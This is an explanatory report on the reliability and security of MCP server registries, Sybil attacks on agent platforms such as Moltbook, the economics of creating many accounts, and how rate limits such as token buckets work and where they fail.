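Only 195 of the 400 servers (48.8%) completed the opening exchange of messages. Another 150 (37.5%) failed to start properly, 53 (13.3%) needed credentials, and two had unavailable packages. Researchers usually blame missing credentials, but almost three quarters of the failures here were servers that didn't start properly. Some servers might have succeeded on a second attempt, so 48.8% is a minimum. Afsar also tested 24 hand-picked servers, of which 16 started, and attributes the better result to the selection,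 though chance might explain the difference in a group that small.

Afsar's pool leaves out about 70% of the registry, including every server that runs only on its owner's machines. The evidence on these hosted servers is patchier. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 464 internet-facing MCP servers in July 2026, and 41.6% of them were gone three days later. Padilla found the servers through code-hosting sites, internet scans and similar sources, so the figure may not hold for the official registry. With only one follow-up, it is also impossible to tell which servers had closed and which were briefly down.

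Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 hosted servers from the official registry and Smithery, a commercial directory, and 76 accepted. Neither part of the sample gives a reliable overall success rate. The Smithery part took equal numbers of popular, middling and obscure servers, and the official part had only 29 servers, whereas Afsar counted more than 13,000 registry entries with a hosted version in August.

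Owners seldom remove old entries. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 snapshots of the MCP registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, which together contained 19,099 server names. Only 133 of those names were missing at the end. If servers fail at rates close to those above and their entries stay, dead entries will accumulate, much like the ERC-8004 registrations that have no link to a descriptive file. A directory whose entries expire would remove an agent that stopped renewing, but an agent that renews on a timer could stay listed after its main function had failed.

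### Descriptions that stay while the service changes

Registry text changes slowly. Of the 18,748 servers that Bharti could follow across at least ten intervals between snapshots, 75.2% never changed anything in their entry. Among servers followed for 89 days, 6.85% rewrote their description. (Afsar cites Bharti for a figure of 8.6% that ever did so, which does not appear in the revised paper.)

The changes are also very unevenly spread. On a typical day about 1.47% of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on a random set of servers, the share that had changed at least once after 30 days would be

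1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

but Bharti measured about 12%. The same few servers keep changing, and the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes.

An unchanged description in the registry doesn't show that the service behind it is unchanged. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, and found no tool definitions in any of them. A tool definition gives a tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it takes. The registry's format has no field for tool definitions, so a client receives them only when it connects to the server. An owner could replace a tool that reads calendars with one that deletes them without changing the registry entry.

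Server descriptions show some of these hidden changes, because the descriptions of 861 servers in Bharti's data include a tool count. Owners changed these counts 265 times, and 248 of the changes were increases. One server went from 8 tools to 27 in a day. These figures leave out any changes that owners didn't add to the descriptions.

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one, and found that the description, software package or address had changed in 51.1% of them. Kraishan classes 40.6% as having changed silently, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. This category is broad, since about nine in ten of the servers in it had a rewritten description, and some of those edits may have only fixed a typo.

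A smaller, more worrying group of 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900) kept their names but moved their addresses to different hosts. Kraishan thinks most were ordinary migrations, but the registry can't distinguish a migration from a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify clients of the change if they installed the server earlier.

Kraishan's percentages look much higher than Bharti's mainly because they exclude servers with a single version. Of all 21,643 servers, about 15% had had a description rewritten since the registry's first records in September 2025, which is plausible given Bharti's 7% in three months. The different registry totals are also consistent, since Afsar's two counts imply that the registry was gaining about 195 servers a day that summer.

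Both studies found that entries change most when they are new. In Kraishan's data, the typical server that changed at all did so on the day it was first published. In a group that Bharti followed from arrival, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A single review at the time of listing is therefore more likely to become outdated quickly than a later one.

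In a commercial scanner of MCP entries run by Bharti, 747 of 18,543 verdicts referred to text that owners had since replaced. Bharti tested a rule that rechecks the 5% of servers with the most past changes. It caught only about a fifth of the known servers that later rewrote their descriptions, and roughly half of all the servers that did so were newcomers with no history. Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description at review, reviewing the description again whenever the hash changes, and regularly sweeping the whole registry to catch anything missed. Hashing the description can't reveal a changed tool, though. To detect that, the client would have to hash the tool list it receives on connecting.

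### Lookalike names

A fraudster could send the developer the same inspection reminder from hill-garage.example, with a hyphen. The domain would have a valid certificate and a correctly formatted card, perhaps signed. Her agent would correctly verify that the card came from hill-garage.example, and then book with the fraudster.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, includes name collisions and squatting on tool names. MCP does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so a client identifies a server by its web address or its location on the computer.

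The MCP registry's prefixes stop a stranger from publishing under the garage's exact name, but someone with a similar GitHub account name can still publish under a similar prefix. A careful person may notice the hyphen that distinguishes the two names, but an agent that searches by task may ignore the prefix.

A name could also pass to someone else. Bharti recorded 778 cases in which a name disappeared from the registry and later returned, only 12 of them with a different description. Most cases were probably technical glitches. The data don't show who controlled a name before and after, though a new owner would have needed the same GitHub account or domain.

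None of the three registry studies counted lookalikes. Afsar compared the tool descriptions of the 195 servers that started and found no near-duplicates between different servers, but the sample is too small to show that copying is rare. Even if each of the 7,258 servers in the pool had exactly one copy there, a random 195 would contain only two or three complete pairs on average. Afsar's comparison of wording would also miss copies with reworded descriptions.

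### Choosing a service without a human check

Dead entries are the least dangerous of these failures for an agent that chooses by itself, because it can detect them. If about half of all servers start, the agent needs to try two on average to find one that works.

Trying a locally run server is risky. To find out whether it starts, the agent has to run a stranger's code on the developer's computer, which may expose her files and passwords. A hosted server avoids this risk, but it often doesn't show its tools until the client logs in, as with 63 of the 76 reachable servers in Sohail's sample.

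The signals an outside system can check beforehand are weak. In Kraishan's scan of the code of 14,353 servers, a project's GitHub stars, a common measure of popularity, had almost no correlation with its number of security problems. The scan flagged 11.1% of the servers for a serious weakness. After checking a sample by hand, Kraishan lowered the estimate to about 7.6%, mostly servers that accept connections without a login. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding, so such changes are a modest warning sign. The scan found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, though it could have missed disguised ones.

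MCP also lets owners label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are only the owner's claims. In Afsar's sample, 58.8% of the 2,766 tools had no such labels.

Kraishan suggests that clients record a server's host and a hash of its software at first use, and alert the user if either changes. This would have flagged all 370 address changes, most of them probably harmless. An agent with no user to ask would have to either stop using the service or accept the new address, and accepting every change would make the check useless. The check also doesn't help an agent choose a server for the first time, because there is no earlier record to compare it with.

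MCP clients have traditionally avoided the problem by connecting only to servers that someone has configured in advance. The developer could likewise approve each service her agent discovers before the agent uses it. The agent would bring her the garage's card, and she would check the domain against an old invoice. After that, the agent would book there without asking her until the address changed. The first booking would be less convenient, and an agent that needed a new service at three in the morning would have to wait for her to wake up.

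## How many agents one operator can run

The developer has one agent, but her computer could run more, and in Moltbook's first days she could have registered as many as she liked. An operator can run several agents honestly. For example, a company may have one that answers customers and another that orders supplies, both under its own name. Running several agents becomes a Sybil attack when one party passes its accounts off as independent. Someone with 500 such accounts can vote a post to the top of a forum, claim a free allowance 500 times, or praise their own agent in reviews, as fake reviewers on ERC-8004 appear to do.

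### What Douceur proved

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur asked whether a system could stop one party from presenting several identities without a central authority vouching for its members. In his model, the parties know each other only through messages on a shared network. Every message arrives, nobody can block anyone else, and everyone has sound encryption. Each honest party presents one identity, while dishonest parties try to present several. Real networks are harder to defend, so an attack that works in the model should work on them too.

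Without an authority to vouch for identities, a party must test newcomers itself or rely on others it has already accepted. The test has to be a task that one party couldn't do twice at the same time, such as a hard computational puzzle. But it must also be easy enough for the weakest computer that has to be let in. If an old laptop must be able to pass, an attacker with 50 times the laptop's resources can present 50 identities.

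That limit holds only if everyone solves the puzzle at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can solve puzzles one after another on the same machine and create accounts without limit. The message board Bulletin lets newcomers solve its puzzle whenever they like, so a single processor could create 1.5 million accounts there in 18 days.

Vouching does little to limit how many identities one operator can hold. If a newcomer needs ten accepted members to vouch for it, an attacker with ten accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. If members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with the weakest permitted computer can pass the tests of ten members under one identity, then those of another ten under a second, and so on. With 1,000 honest members, that yields 100 identities. If every dishonest party held 100 identities and every honest party held one, dishonest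 parties would need to be only about one in 200 to control a third of all identities.

A system with no authority could avoid these problems if all parties had nearly equal resources, everyone tested every identity at the same time, and each identity needed more vouchers than there were dishonest parties. Douceur argues that no large system can meet these conditions. That is a judgement about real systems, not part of the proof, but it is hard to dispute when home computers and data centres share a network.

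Moltbook had a defense despite this result, because the company that ran the forum could have acted as the authority. It relied on X instead, much as the MCP registry relies on GitHub and the domain name system. Douceur calls this arrangement implicit certification and warns that an apparently unrelated change elsewhere can undermine it. For example, Moltbook's claim step would become weaker if X made new accounts easier to open. ERC-8004 is closer to Douceur's setting, since nobody there vouches for the owners and the network only collects a fee.

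### Who pays when names are free

An operator can also use many names in succession, cheating under one, then dropping it for another. Friedman and Resnick (1999) studied this as a game in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, later published in the *Journal of Economics and Management Strategy* (2001). In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get one point each, and two cheaters get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator gets two points, and the cooperator loses one. Everyone can see the full record of each name, and in each round some players leave and new ones replace them.

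Nearly everyone cooperates when names are permanent, because the other players punish a cheat in the next round. A cheat who can get a new name for free can escape that punishment by returning as a newcomer, because nobody can tell them from a real one. The players could all agree to stop cooperating after any offence, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

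A convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" does work. Newcomers cooperate, and established players are allowed to cheat them some of the time. This makes it unattractive to cheat and then change names, because the cheat is treated as a newcomer again. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players must cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers to cancel out the extra point that a cheat gains.

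Each time this happens, the newcomer ends up two points worse off than under mutual cooperation and the established player one point better off, so one point is lost. A newcomer's first partner is an established player nine times out of ten, and the average loss per player is therefore

0.9 × 0.58 × 1 ≈ 0.53 points

out of the ten that an average stay of ten rounds would otherwise bring. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable convention does appreciably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

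Distrust thus puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, although they did nothing to cause it. They may make up some of this loss later, when they in turn have the advantage over other newcomers, unless they leave early. In the paper's examples from the early web, some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before they shipped, and people who traded playing cards by post expected the person without a reputation to send first.

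Entry fees could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may also exclude a poor honest player. The authors prefer giving each person one permanent pseudonym per community, which requires someone to check people's identities.

If a platform treats newcomers with suspicion, how they become established matters. In the paper's model, a name with no record of past dealings remains a newcomer however old it is. If a platform looked only at age, an operator could register 10,000 accounts today and leave them idle until their probation ended. The developer with one new agent would have to wait just as long, even though she would want to use hers in the meantime.

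### Why the hundredth account costs less than the first

The cost of *s* accounts can be written as a fixed part *F*, which the operator pays once, plus a marginal part *c* for each account:

C(s) = F + s × c

The average cost per account is *F*/*s* + *c*. As *s* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the average approaches *c*.

Suppose an operator buys a $600 computer. At the illustrative prices used earlier, running an agent that visits Moltbook every four hours costs 42 cents a week, or $21.84 a year. Accounts that share a simple script cost almost nothing beyond the computer.

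| Accounts | Average first-year cost if each runs a model | Average if one script runs them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $621.84 | $600.00 |
| 10 | $81.84 | $60.00 |
| 100 | $27.84 | $6.00 |
| 1,000 | $22.44 | $0.60 |

The developer already owns her computer, so a second agent would cost her only $21.84 a year.

Shared equipment usually has a limited capacity. If one item costs *K* and supports up to *m* accounts, the operator has to buy another each time the existing ones are full. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) applied this version of the formula to Google accounts that required phone verification, using published prices from 2013 and 2014. A service sold verification codes for 14 cents, and each code verified one account. A SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents, and its number could verify at least five accounts. Each account also needed an email address and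 a solved CAPTCHA, which together cost 0.57 cents.

Sixty accounts with a separate code for each would cost 60 × $0.1457, or $8.74. With 12 SIM cards at the higher price, they would cost

12 × $0.42 + 60 × $0.0057 = $5.38

and at the lower price $2.02. A company that assumed one phone number per account would therefore overestimate an attacker's costs by a factor of between 1.6 and 4.3. Sellers were offering verified accounts for as little as 8.5 cents at the time, well below the 14.57 cents that a separately verified one would cost. This fits with sharing, though it doesn't prove it.

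Higher prices can fall on honest users instead of attackers. If codes cost one cent more, an honest person with one account pays the extra cent, while an attacker who uses SIM cards pays nothing extra. With SIM cards at 42 cents, a limit of three accounts per number would raise the attacker's bill back to $8.74. The limit wouldn't affect people with one account, but it would affect anyone with a good reason to keep four or more accounts on one number.

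### Making the cost recur

A registration fee also costs less per week the longer an account stays active. A $1 fee comes to a cent a week over 100 weeks. Bonds have a similar weakness. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows that if people can divide a resource, reuse it and move it between accounts, they can keep their influence without buying it again in each period. Money and computers both fit this description.

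The same group's *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) asks what would make the cost grow with both the number of accounts and the time they stay active. The target is

C(s, T) ≥ s × T / A

where *T* is the number of periods and the unit of cost is what an honest participant spends to keep one account active for one period. *A* is the speed advantage of the attacker's best hardware over an ordinary computer. With an *A* of 5, an attacker pays at least a fifth of the honest price for every account in every period.

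The paper proposes a scheme that works as follows:

1. At the start of each period, a public service publishes a fresh random number.
2. Each account's software combines this number with the account's public key and the number of the period. The result is the input to a computation.
3. The software runs a verifiable delay function, a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra processors can't shorten the chain, but anyone can check the answer in a fraction of a second.
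4. The software signs the answer and sends it to a public log before a deadline that is the same for everyone.

An account counts as active for the period only if its answer arrives in time. The scheme meets four conditions, and the paper proves that together they are enough to reach the target.

| Condition | How the scheme meets it | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Work bound to one identity | The account's key is part of the input | Do one computation and sign it for every account |
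| Freshness | Nobody knows the random number in advance | Compute the answers ahead of time, one after another |
| Shared deadline | All answers are due at the same moment | Serve hundreds of times as many accounts from one processor by spreading the work over an hour |
| Work that cannot be batched | Each account needs its own chain of calculations | Keep thousands of accounts active at almost no cost |

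Binding and the ban on batching keep the total computation high. Freshness and the shared deadline force the attacker to do all of it in the same few seconds, which requires many processors at once.

Maleki and colleagues compared their scheme with a signed heartbeat, a short message signed with the account's key to show that its holder is still there. This heartbeat is unrelated to OpenClaw's timer. It meets the first three conditions but requires almost no work. One laptop processor core kept 79,867 accounts active with heartbeats in a two-second period. In tests of the delay function with 1, 8 and 24 cores, each core kept exactly one account active.

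The paper estimates that one graphics card can do as much work on puzzles like Bulletin's as 3,500 ordinary cores, and a mining chip as much as 65 million. The fastest known processor runs the delay function only two to eight times as fast as an ordinary one, though the paper allows for 28 times as fast with a hypothetical custom chip. Against 10,000 honest participants, an attacker would hold 89% of the active accounts with one core if the system used heartbeats, and 26% with one graphics card if it used puzzles. If the system used the delay function, an attacker with an assumed sevenfold speed advantage would hold 6.5% with 100 cores and 41% with 1,000.

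Running many accounts costs little. If each account must do ten seconds of honest work every hour, the minimum cost is about half a cent per account per month. Getting enough machines is harder, because a million accounts would need about 143,000 cores at the same moment every hour. Renting the cores only for those moments would cost about six times the minimum, or roughly $28,000 a month for the million accounts.

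The scheme doesn't limit registration or detect who is behind an account. A company that openly runs 50 agents needs as many processors as someone who runs 50 in secret. Honest operators must do the work even when no one is attacking. A home computer that is asleep at the deadline loses its place for that period. The proof that batching is impossible holds in an idealised model of the mathematics, and in practice the claim depends on no shortcut being known.

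A platform for agents could instead repeat a language challenge like Xu and Li's every hour. At $1 per million tokens, this would cost all operators, including honest ones, about $1.20 per account per month, far more than the delay function. But one machine can run a model for many accounts, so the platform would have much less control over how many accounts an operator could keep active at once.

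### What an average of 88 hides

Moltbook imposed neither a recurring cost nor a limit on registration. Wiz's figure of 88 agents per owner comes from dividing 1.5 million registered agents by about 17,000 owners. This average is much less informative than the owner count, which looks sound because Li independently identified 18,651 X accounts that owned agents in data up to 10 February.

Gal Nagli, who carried out Wiz's research, created many of the accounts himself. He wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 with a single agent, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*. Fortune reported a few days later that he had directed his agent to register 1 million. If Moltbook's total included all these accounts, he created between a third and two-thirds of it. Without the 1 million, the average number of agents per operator would fall from 88 to 29.

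The average could be 88 agents per owner even if almost every owner had only one. For example, it would be about 88 if 16,999 owners had one agent each and one owner had 1,483,001.

About 20,900 agents had posted by 2 February, only 1.2 per owner. In the profiles that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected up to 9 March, 99.99% of the 106,916 linked X accounts controlled exactly one agent. By late March, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* had found about 175,000 active accounts, still a small fraction of those registered.

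One X account is not necessarily one person, though. In Li's data, 30.9% of the owner accounts had no followers, as one would expect of accounts opened just to claim an agent. Another 6.7% had handles made of five letters and eight digits, a common pattern in automatically created accounts.

Similar names may also indicate that one operator runs several agents. Li found that 6,823 of 22,020 early agents (31%) shared a base name with at least two others, as in "MoltBot_1" and "MoltBot_2". The largest group had 167 agents called "coalition_node", a name that many strangers are unlikely to have chosen independently. But another group had 125 agents named after GPT, which is an obvious choice for anyone.

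Most owners probably had one active agent, while some ran dozens or hundreds.

### Four accounts and a third of the comments

An operator doesn't need many accounts to dominate a forum. Four accounts wrote 131,399 (32.4%) of the 405,707 comments that Li collected up to 5 February. The busiest, EnronEnjoyer, wrote 46,074.

To test whether the four accounts were working together, Li measured the time between their comments on the 877 posts where at least two of them had commented. These gaps should vary widely if the accounts were unrelated, but cluster around a short interval if a script was going through a list of posts and commenting from each account in turn. The median gap was 12 seconds, and about three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute.

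Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Of the four accounts' comments with usable timestamps, 99.8% were posted on 5 February. Almost all went to posts with fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% of ordinary comments. They arrived about 12 minutes after the post on average, while ordinary comments took 2.4 hours.

The wording of the comments complicates this. Li used a language model to convert each comment into numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the comments were. Comments by the same account among the four had an average similarity of only 0.157, against 0.258 for other accounts, although a single operator might be expected to repeat itself. Li concludes that there were either several operators or one who deliberately varied the text. Comments by two different accounts among the four were about as similar (0.160). This would make sense if all four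 drew on one pool of text, but it proves little without a figure for pairs of unrelated accounts.

Li calls the 12-second gap direct evidence of coordination, which is a little too strong. Fast programs that watch the feed of new posts will comment soon after one another, even if strangers own them. Other fast programs were active that day, including one that wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours. A better test would compare the four accounts with programs like that one. A single operator, or a group working together, is still the most likely explanation.

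The four accounts' 32.4% share is less certain. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a peak of 2.2 million comments in a single day between 4 and 6 February, more than five times Li's whole early sample. If much of that activity came before Li's cutoff, the sample missed most of it, and their true share could be far lower. Li also gives their share of early comment activity as 64% in another passage, without explaining the difference. Li acknowledges that the work took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors.

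Li's attempt to separate human from autonomous posting by timing doesn't settle who was behind the accounts either. It leaves out the 82% of authors with fewer than five posts. The share it labels autonomous was 9.2% just before Moltbook's shutdown, 47.9% in the days after the restart and 39.3% a few days later. Part of this swing may come from the short periods, since an agent's posting has less time to become irregular. When Li extended the data from ten days to fourteen, authors who had seemed regular looked less so, which lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points.

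Regular timing also doesn't indicate how many accounts an operator has, since one person could put 167 agents on a timer. Agents with batch names differed slightly from the rest in their timing, but not in a consistent direction.

A limit on registrations wouldn't have stopped the four accounts, because an ordinary household might have that many agents. The accounts could write so much because, according to Li, Moltbook had no rate limit to prevent an operator from posting thousands of times a minute.

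## How a rate limit works and where it fails

A rate limit is a cap on how many actions a client may take in a given time. It would stop the developer's agent from commenting every second if a fault sent it into a loop, and it would slow a spammer's script. The server has to accept or refuse each request immediately, so it needs a rule that takes little memory and almost no computation.

### The token bucket

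Many services use a token bucket. The tokens here are permits and have nothing to do with the pieces of text that language models process. For each account, the server stores the number of tokens left and the time it last updated that number. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) gives the procedure:

1. A new account starts with a full bucket of *B* tokens.
2. When a request arrives, the server multiplies the time since the last update by the refill rate *r* and adds that many tokens, but never fills the bucket beyond *B*.
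3. If at least one token is available, the server removes it and carries out the request. An expensive action may take several tokens.
4. If there are too few tokens, the server refuses the request.

Suppose a bucket holds five tokens, refills at one a minute and is full at noon.

| Time | Tokens on arrival | Requests | Accepted | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 12:02:30 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
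| 12:10:00 | 5 (8 without the cap) | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The server accepts 12 requests in ten minutes. The most it could ever accept follows from counting tokens. At the start of any period of length *T*, the bucket holds at most *B* tokens, and it gains at most *rT* more. Each action uses one, and the balance can't go below zero, so

actions in time T ≤ B + rT

Here that is 5 + 1 × 10 = 15. The agent fell three short because three tokens overflowed while it was idle.

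The bucket size *B* sets the largest burst, and the refill rate *r* sets the long-run pace. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (Farkiani, Liu and Crowley, 2025) tested a bucket of 100 tokens with 80 new ones a minute, which allows 100 + 80 × 5 = 500 requests in five minutes. The paper equates this with 144,000 requests a day, but that would require the bucket to be full at the start of every five-minute period. If it is full only at the start of the day, the maximum is 100 + 80 × 1,440 = 115,300.

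### The sliding window

With a sliding window, the server stores a timestamp for each request it accepts. When a new request arrives, the server deletes timestamps older than, say, 60 seconds and accepts the request if fewer than *N* remain. No 60-second period can then contain more than *N* accepted requests, but the server may have to store *N* timestamps per account instead of two numbers.

A fixed window is simpler. Its counter resets to zero at the start of each minute, so an agent limited to 100 requests per minute can send 100 at 12:00:59 and another 100 at 12:01:00.

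A published limit of "100 requests a minute" is ambiguous. A sliding window allows 100 requests in any minute, while a full bucket of 100 tokens that refills at 100 a minute allows up to 200 in the first minute. Over a day, the totals are nearly equal (144,000 and 144,100).

### What happens after a refusal

The server usually refuses a request with status code 429, which means "too many requests", or with 503. It may add a `Retry-After` header that specifies how long to wait, and a well-built agent waits that long. Without the header, the usual method is exponential backoff, in which the agent waits a random time up to some maximum and doubles the maximum after each further refusal. The randomness keeps refused agents from all retrying at the same moment.

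Retrying immediately can make things worse, because most services also count refused requests against the allowance, according to Farkiani and colleagues. An agent on a heartbeat can leave the job for its next visit. Having ordinary code handle the waiting also saves the operator from paying for a language model to read every refusal.

Farkiani and colleagues designed a client that keeps its own token bucket. It roughly halves its sending rate after a refusal and raises it by a fifth after a success. They replayed 800 requests from a real search log, with 27 users sharing one limit. Compared with exponential backoff, refusals fell by 70%, but the job took 21% longer. When the clients also pooled traffic reports, refusals fell by 93% and the job took 28% longer.

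These methods help only if the client cooperates. A spammer's script can ignore every 429 response and keep sending requests, and the server has to use a little computing time to refuse each one.

### Choosing what to count

Moltbook's interface allows about 100 requests a minute, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*. Counting requests is easy, but it treats reading a profile the same as publishing a post. A server can instead weight requests by how much work they take to process, for instance by deducting five tokens from an agent's allowance for a search and one for a simple lookup. This protects the server, but a short advertisement takes very little work to process and may annoy thousands of readers.

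A platform that counts posts separately has to define what a post is. Twitter used to allow 2,400 a day, but accounts could get around the limit by deleting posts. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) gives the example of an account that posts every six seconds, which would reach the limit after four hours but could continue all day and publish 14,400 posts if it deleted some along the way. The study found 1,715 accounts that had exceeded the limit on at least one day, some with more than 26,000 posts in a day. Twitter could have prevented this by counting each post when it was created, even if it was later deleted.

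Readers' attention is harder to count. One agent commented 1,002 times on a single Moltbook post, according to *Interaction Theater* (2026). A limit of 100 comments a day would have spread those comments over 11 days without preventing any of them. A cap on each agent's comments per thread would prevent most of them, but it would also cut off a long, honest exchange between two agents.

Spam can also push other new posts out of view. *When Agents Talk* describes spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. At that rate, an agent that fetched the 50 newest posts would see only the last 0.6 seconds of activity on the forum.

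### Choosing whom to count

| The limit applies to | How one operator can get around it | Who else may suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Each API key | Register more agents | Operators with one busy agent |
| Each network address | Rent more addresses | People who share an address |
| Each operator | Obtain or borrow more identities | Companies with many honest agents |
| The whole platform | No need to, since one operator can use up the shared allowance | Everyone |

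A limit per key is the easiest to apply, because every request already carries one. But an operator with *n* keys has *n* buckets, so the most that can pass becomes

n × (B + rT)

If Moltbook applies its limit of 100 requests a minute to each key, an operator with 88 agents can send 8,800 requests a minute, or about 12.7 million a day. Few operators had 88 active agents, but more accounts were easy to get.

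The same multiplication weakens limits on newcomers. From 8 February, Moltbook's rules allowed a new agent three posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours. An operator with 1,000 new agents could add 3,000 posts and 20,000 comments without breaking a rule. Those posts would equal about 15% of the median daily total, which *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) puts at 20,421 for March and April. Moltbook required a 20-second pause between comments, so each agent could finish its 20 in under seven minutes, and all 1,000 agents could do this at once.

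A limit per network address would slow that operator down. Bluesky, a social network that also lets programs connect, allows 3,000 requests per address every five minutes. At that rate, 23,000 posts and comments from one address would take more than half an hour. Bluesky also lets each address create at most 100 accounts every five minutes, which still permits 28,800 a day.

Bluesky's limits on accounts and IP addresses are more useful together. Each account may create at most 11,666 records a day, such as posts and likes, and each address may send 3,000 requests every five minutes, or 864,000 a day. If each record takes one request, an operator using one address can run only about 74 accounts at their daily limit, however many it has registered. To run more at that rate, the operator has to rent more addresses. However, students behind one university address would also have to share its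 3,000 requests.

To set a limit per operator, the platform must know which accounts belong to each operator. *TrollThrottle* (Esiyok, Hanzlik and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to set such a limit using cryptography that lets people prove they are enrolled without revealing who they are. A person could use any number of nicknames on any participating website, and a public ledger would add up the comments under all of them. Someone must still make sure that nobody enrols twice.

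A limit for the whole platform protects the servers from overload, whoever causes it. On its own, it would let the operator with 88 agents use up an allowance that the developer's agent also needs. Gateways, which pass many customers' requests on to language models, can have a similar problem. When one customer triggers a 429 from a model, the gateway may stop using that model for all customers for a while. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) proposes pausing only the customer who caused the 429, but still pausing everyone after other errors, which may mean that the model is down.

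### Published limits and observed behaviour

The most active account in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* published 10,235 posts in 61 days, about 168 a day. MCPBundles, a third-party listing of tools for agents, gives Moltbook's limit as one post every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. Over 61 days, that allows

B + 48 × 61 = B + 2,928

posts. To reach 10,235, the account would have needed a starting allowance of more than 7,300 posts, which no sensible bucket would contain. The two figures are incompatible if the limit applied to this account throughout.

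Posting above the limit continued into spring. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) found an account that made 6,384 posts in the 15 days from 19 April, or one every 3.4 minutes. That is almost nine times the listed limit.

But the limit is poorly documented. MCPBundles doesn't run Moltbook, and its listing is undated. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced changes in Moltbook's instruction files up to early March and listed limits on comments and on new agents, but no general limit on posts. Moltbook may have introduced the posting limit late, dropped it, or exempted some accounts. It may also have published the limit in a file for agents to read without enforcing it on the server. A programming error could also let many requests through on one token, if they arrive together and the server checks them all before updating the balance.

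The evidence on comments is stronger because the limit can be dated. From 31 January, Moltbook's instructions allowed each account 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart. On 5 February, the four accounts that Li studied posted at least 118,199 comments, although their combined allowance was 400. The server evidently did not enforce the limit on those accounts that day. This would also reconcile the published limit with Li's statement that Moltbook had none.

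Another prominent agent, eudaemon_0, is a less certain case. It posted 6,224 comments over 11 days, and 48% of the gaps between them were under five seconds, according to *Autoreflection* (2026). But it joined two days before the comment limit appeared and posted its fastest pair of comments one day before the limit, so some of its activity broke no published rule.

### What limits cost honest users

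Honest agents often work in bursts. If the developer's computer sleeps over a weekend, her agent may resume with 30 replies to answer. With 20-second pauses, answering them all takes about ten minutes, which is tolerable. On its first day, the agent would have to leave ten of them unanswered.

A limit per address can also block requests from an honest operator whose average use is low. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes 13 agents that ran on one server and were scheduled to stay within Moltbook's limits. Each agent ran about once every 25 minutes on average, so at ten requests per run, all 13 together would have averaged about five requests a minute. But if all 13 had started at the same moment, a limit of 100 requests a minute for the address would have blocked 30 of their 130 requests.

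Researchers who download a forum need far more requests than an ordinary member. At 100 requests a minute, requesting comments once for each of the 2.19 million posts in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* takes about 15 days. Moltbook also returns at most about 100 comments per request. The study collected 78.8% of all comments and attributes the gap to this cap. De Marzo and colleagues combined several requests to rebuild longer threads. The largest thread they stored had 113,707 comments, which would take more than 1,100 requests.

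Some gaps in research data come from the researchers' own caution. The *Moltbook Observatory Archive* fetched 50 posts every two minutes, or at most 36,000 a day. On 9 February, the forum received 371,085 posts, and the archive caught fewer than 10% of them. The archive made requests far more slowly than the platform's limit of 100 a minute, so that limit was at most an indirect cause of the gap.

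Limits based on human behaviour can also make a useful agent look abusive. Bluesky considered its most active human users when it set its daily maximum of 11,666 records. An agent that added a translation below every new Moltbook post would have stayed under such a limit in October, when the forum received about 10,000 posts a day, but would have exceeded it on a typical day in March or April.

One remedy is for fast agents to state how much traffic they expect to send. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a draft standard that expired in September, proposed a discovery file for this purpose. Its example declares an average of ten requests a second and a peak of 100, and indicates that the agent will slow down when it receives a 429. A website could then tell a busy agent from a faulty one, but it would still have to decide whether to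 allow ten requests a second to any agent that asks for them.

### Limits that rise with age

Under a graduated limit, an account's allowance grows as the account ages or builds a good record. Moltbook's first-day cap is a simple version with one step. It restricts an honest newcomer only slightly, since an agent that visits every four hours can still write three comments per visit. It also gives the platform a day to notice that 1,000 similar accounts have appeared.

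An operator can register the accounts early and wait. If the listed limits applied after the first day, the 1,000 agents could then publish 48,000 posts and 100,000 comments a day, which is 16 times as many posts and five times as many comments as on the first day.

Some Moltbook accounts may have avoided the first-day cap this way. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, new agents published an average of 3.57 posts on their first day after the cap appeared, which would be impossible if the cap of three applied to all of them. The cap may have been weakly enforced, or some agents may have registered earlier and only begun posting then. On 9 February, the day after the cap appeared, 73,750 accounts posted for the first time. Their registration dates are unknown, but Moltbook already had about 1.5 million accounts by then, most of them idle.

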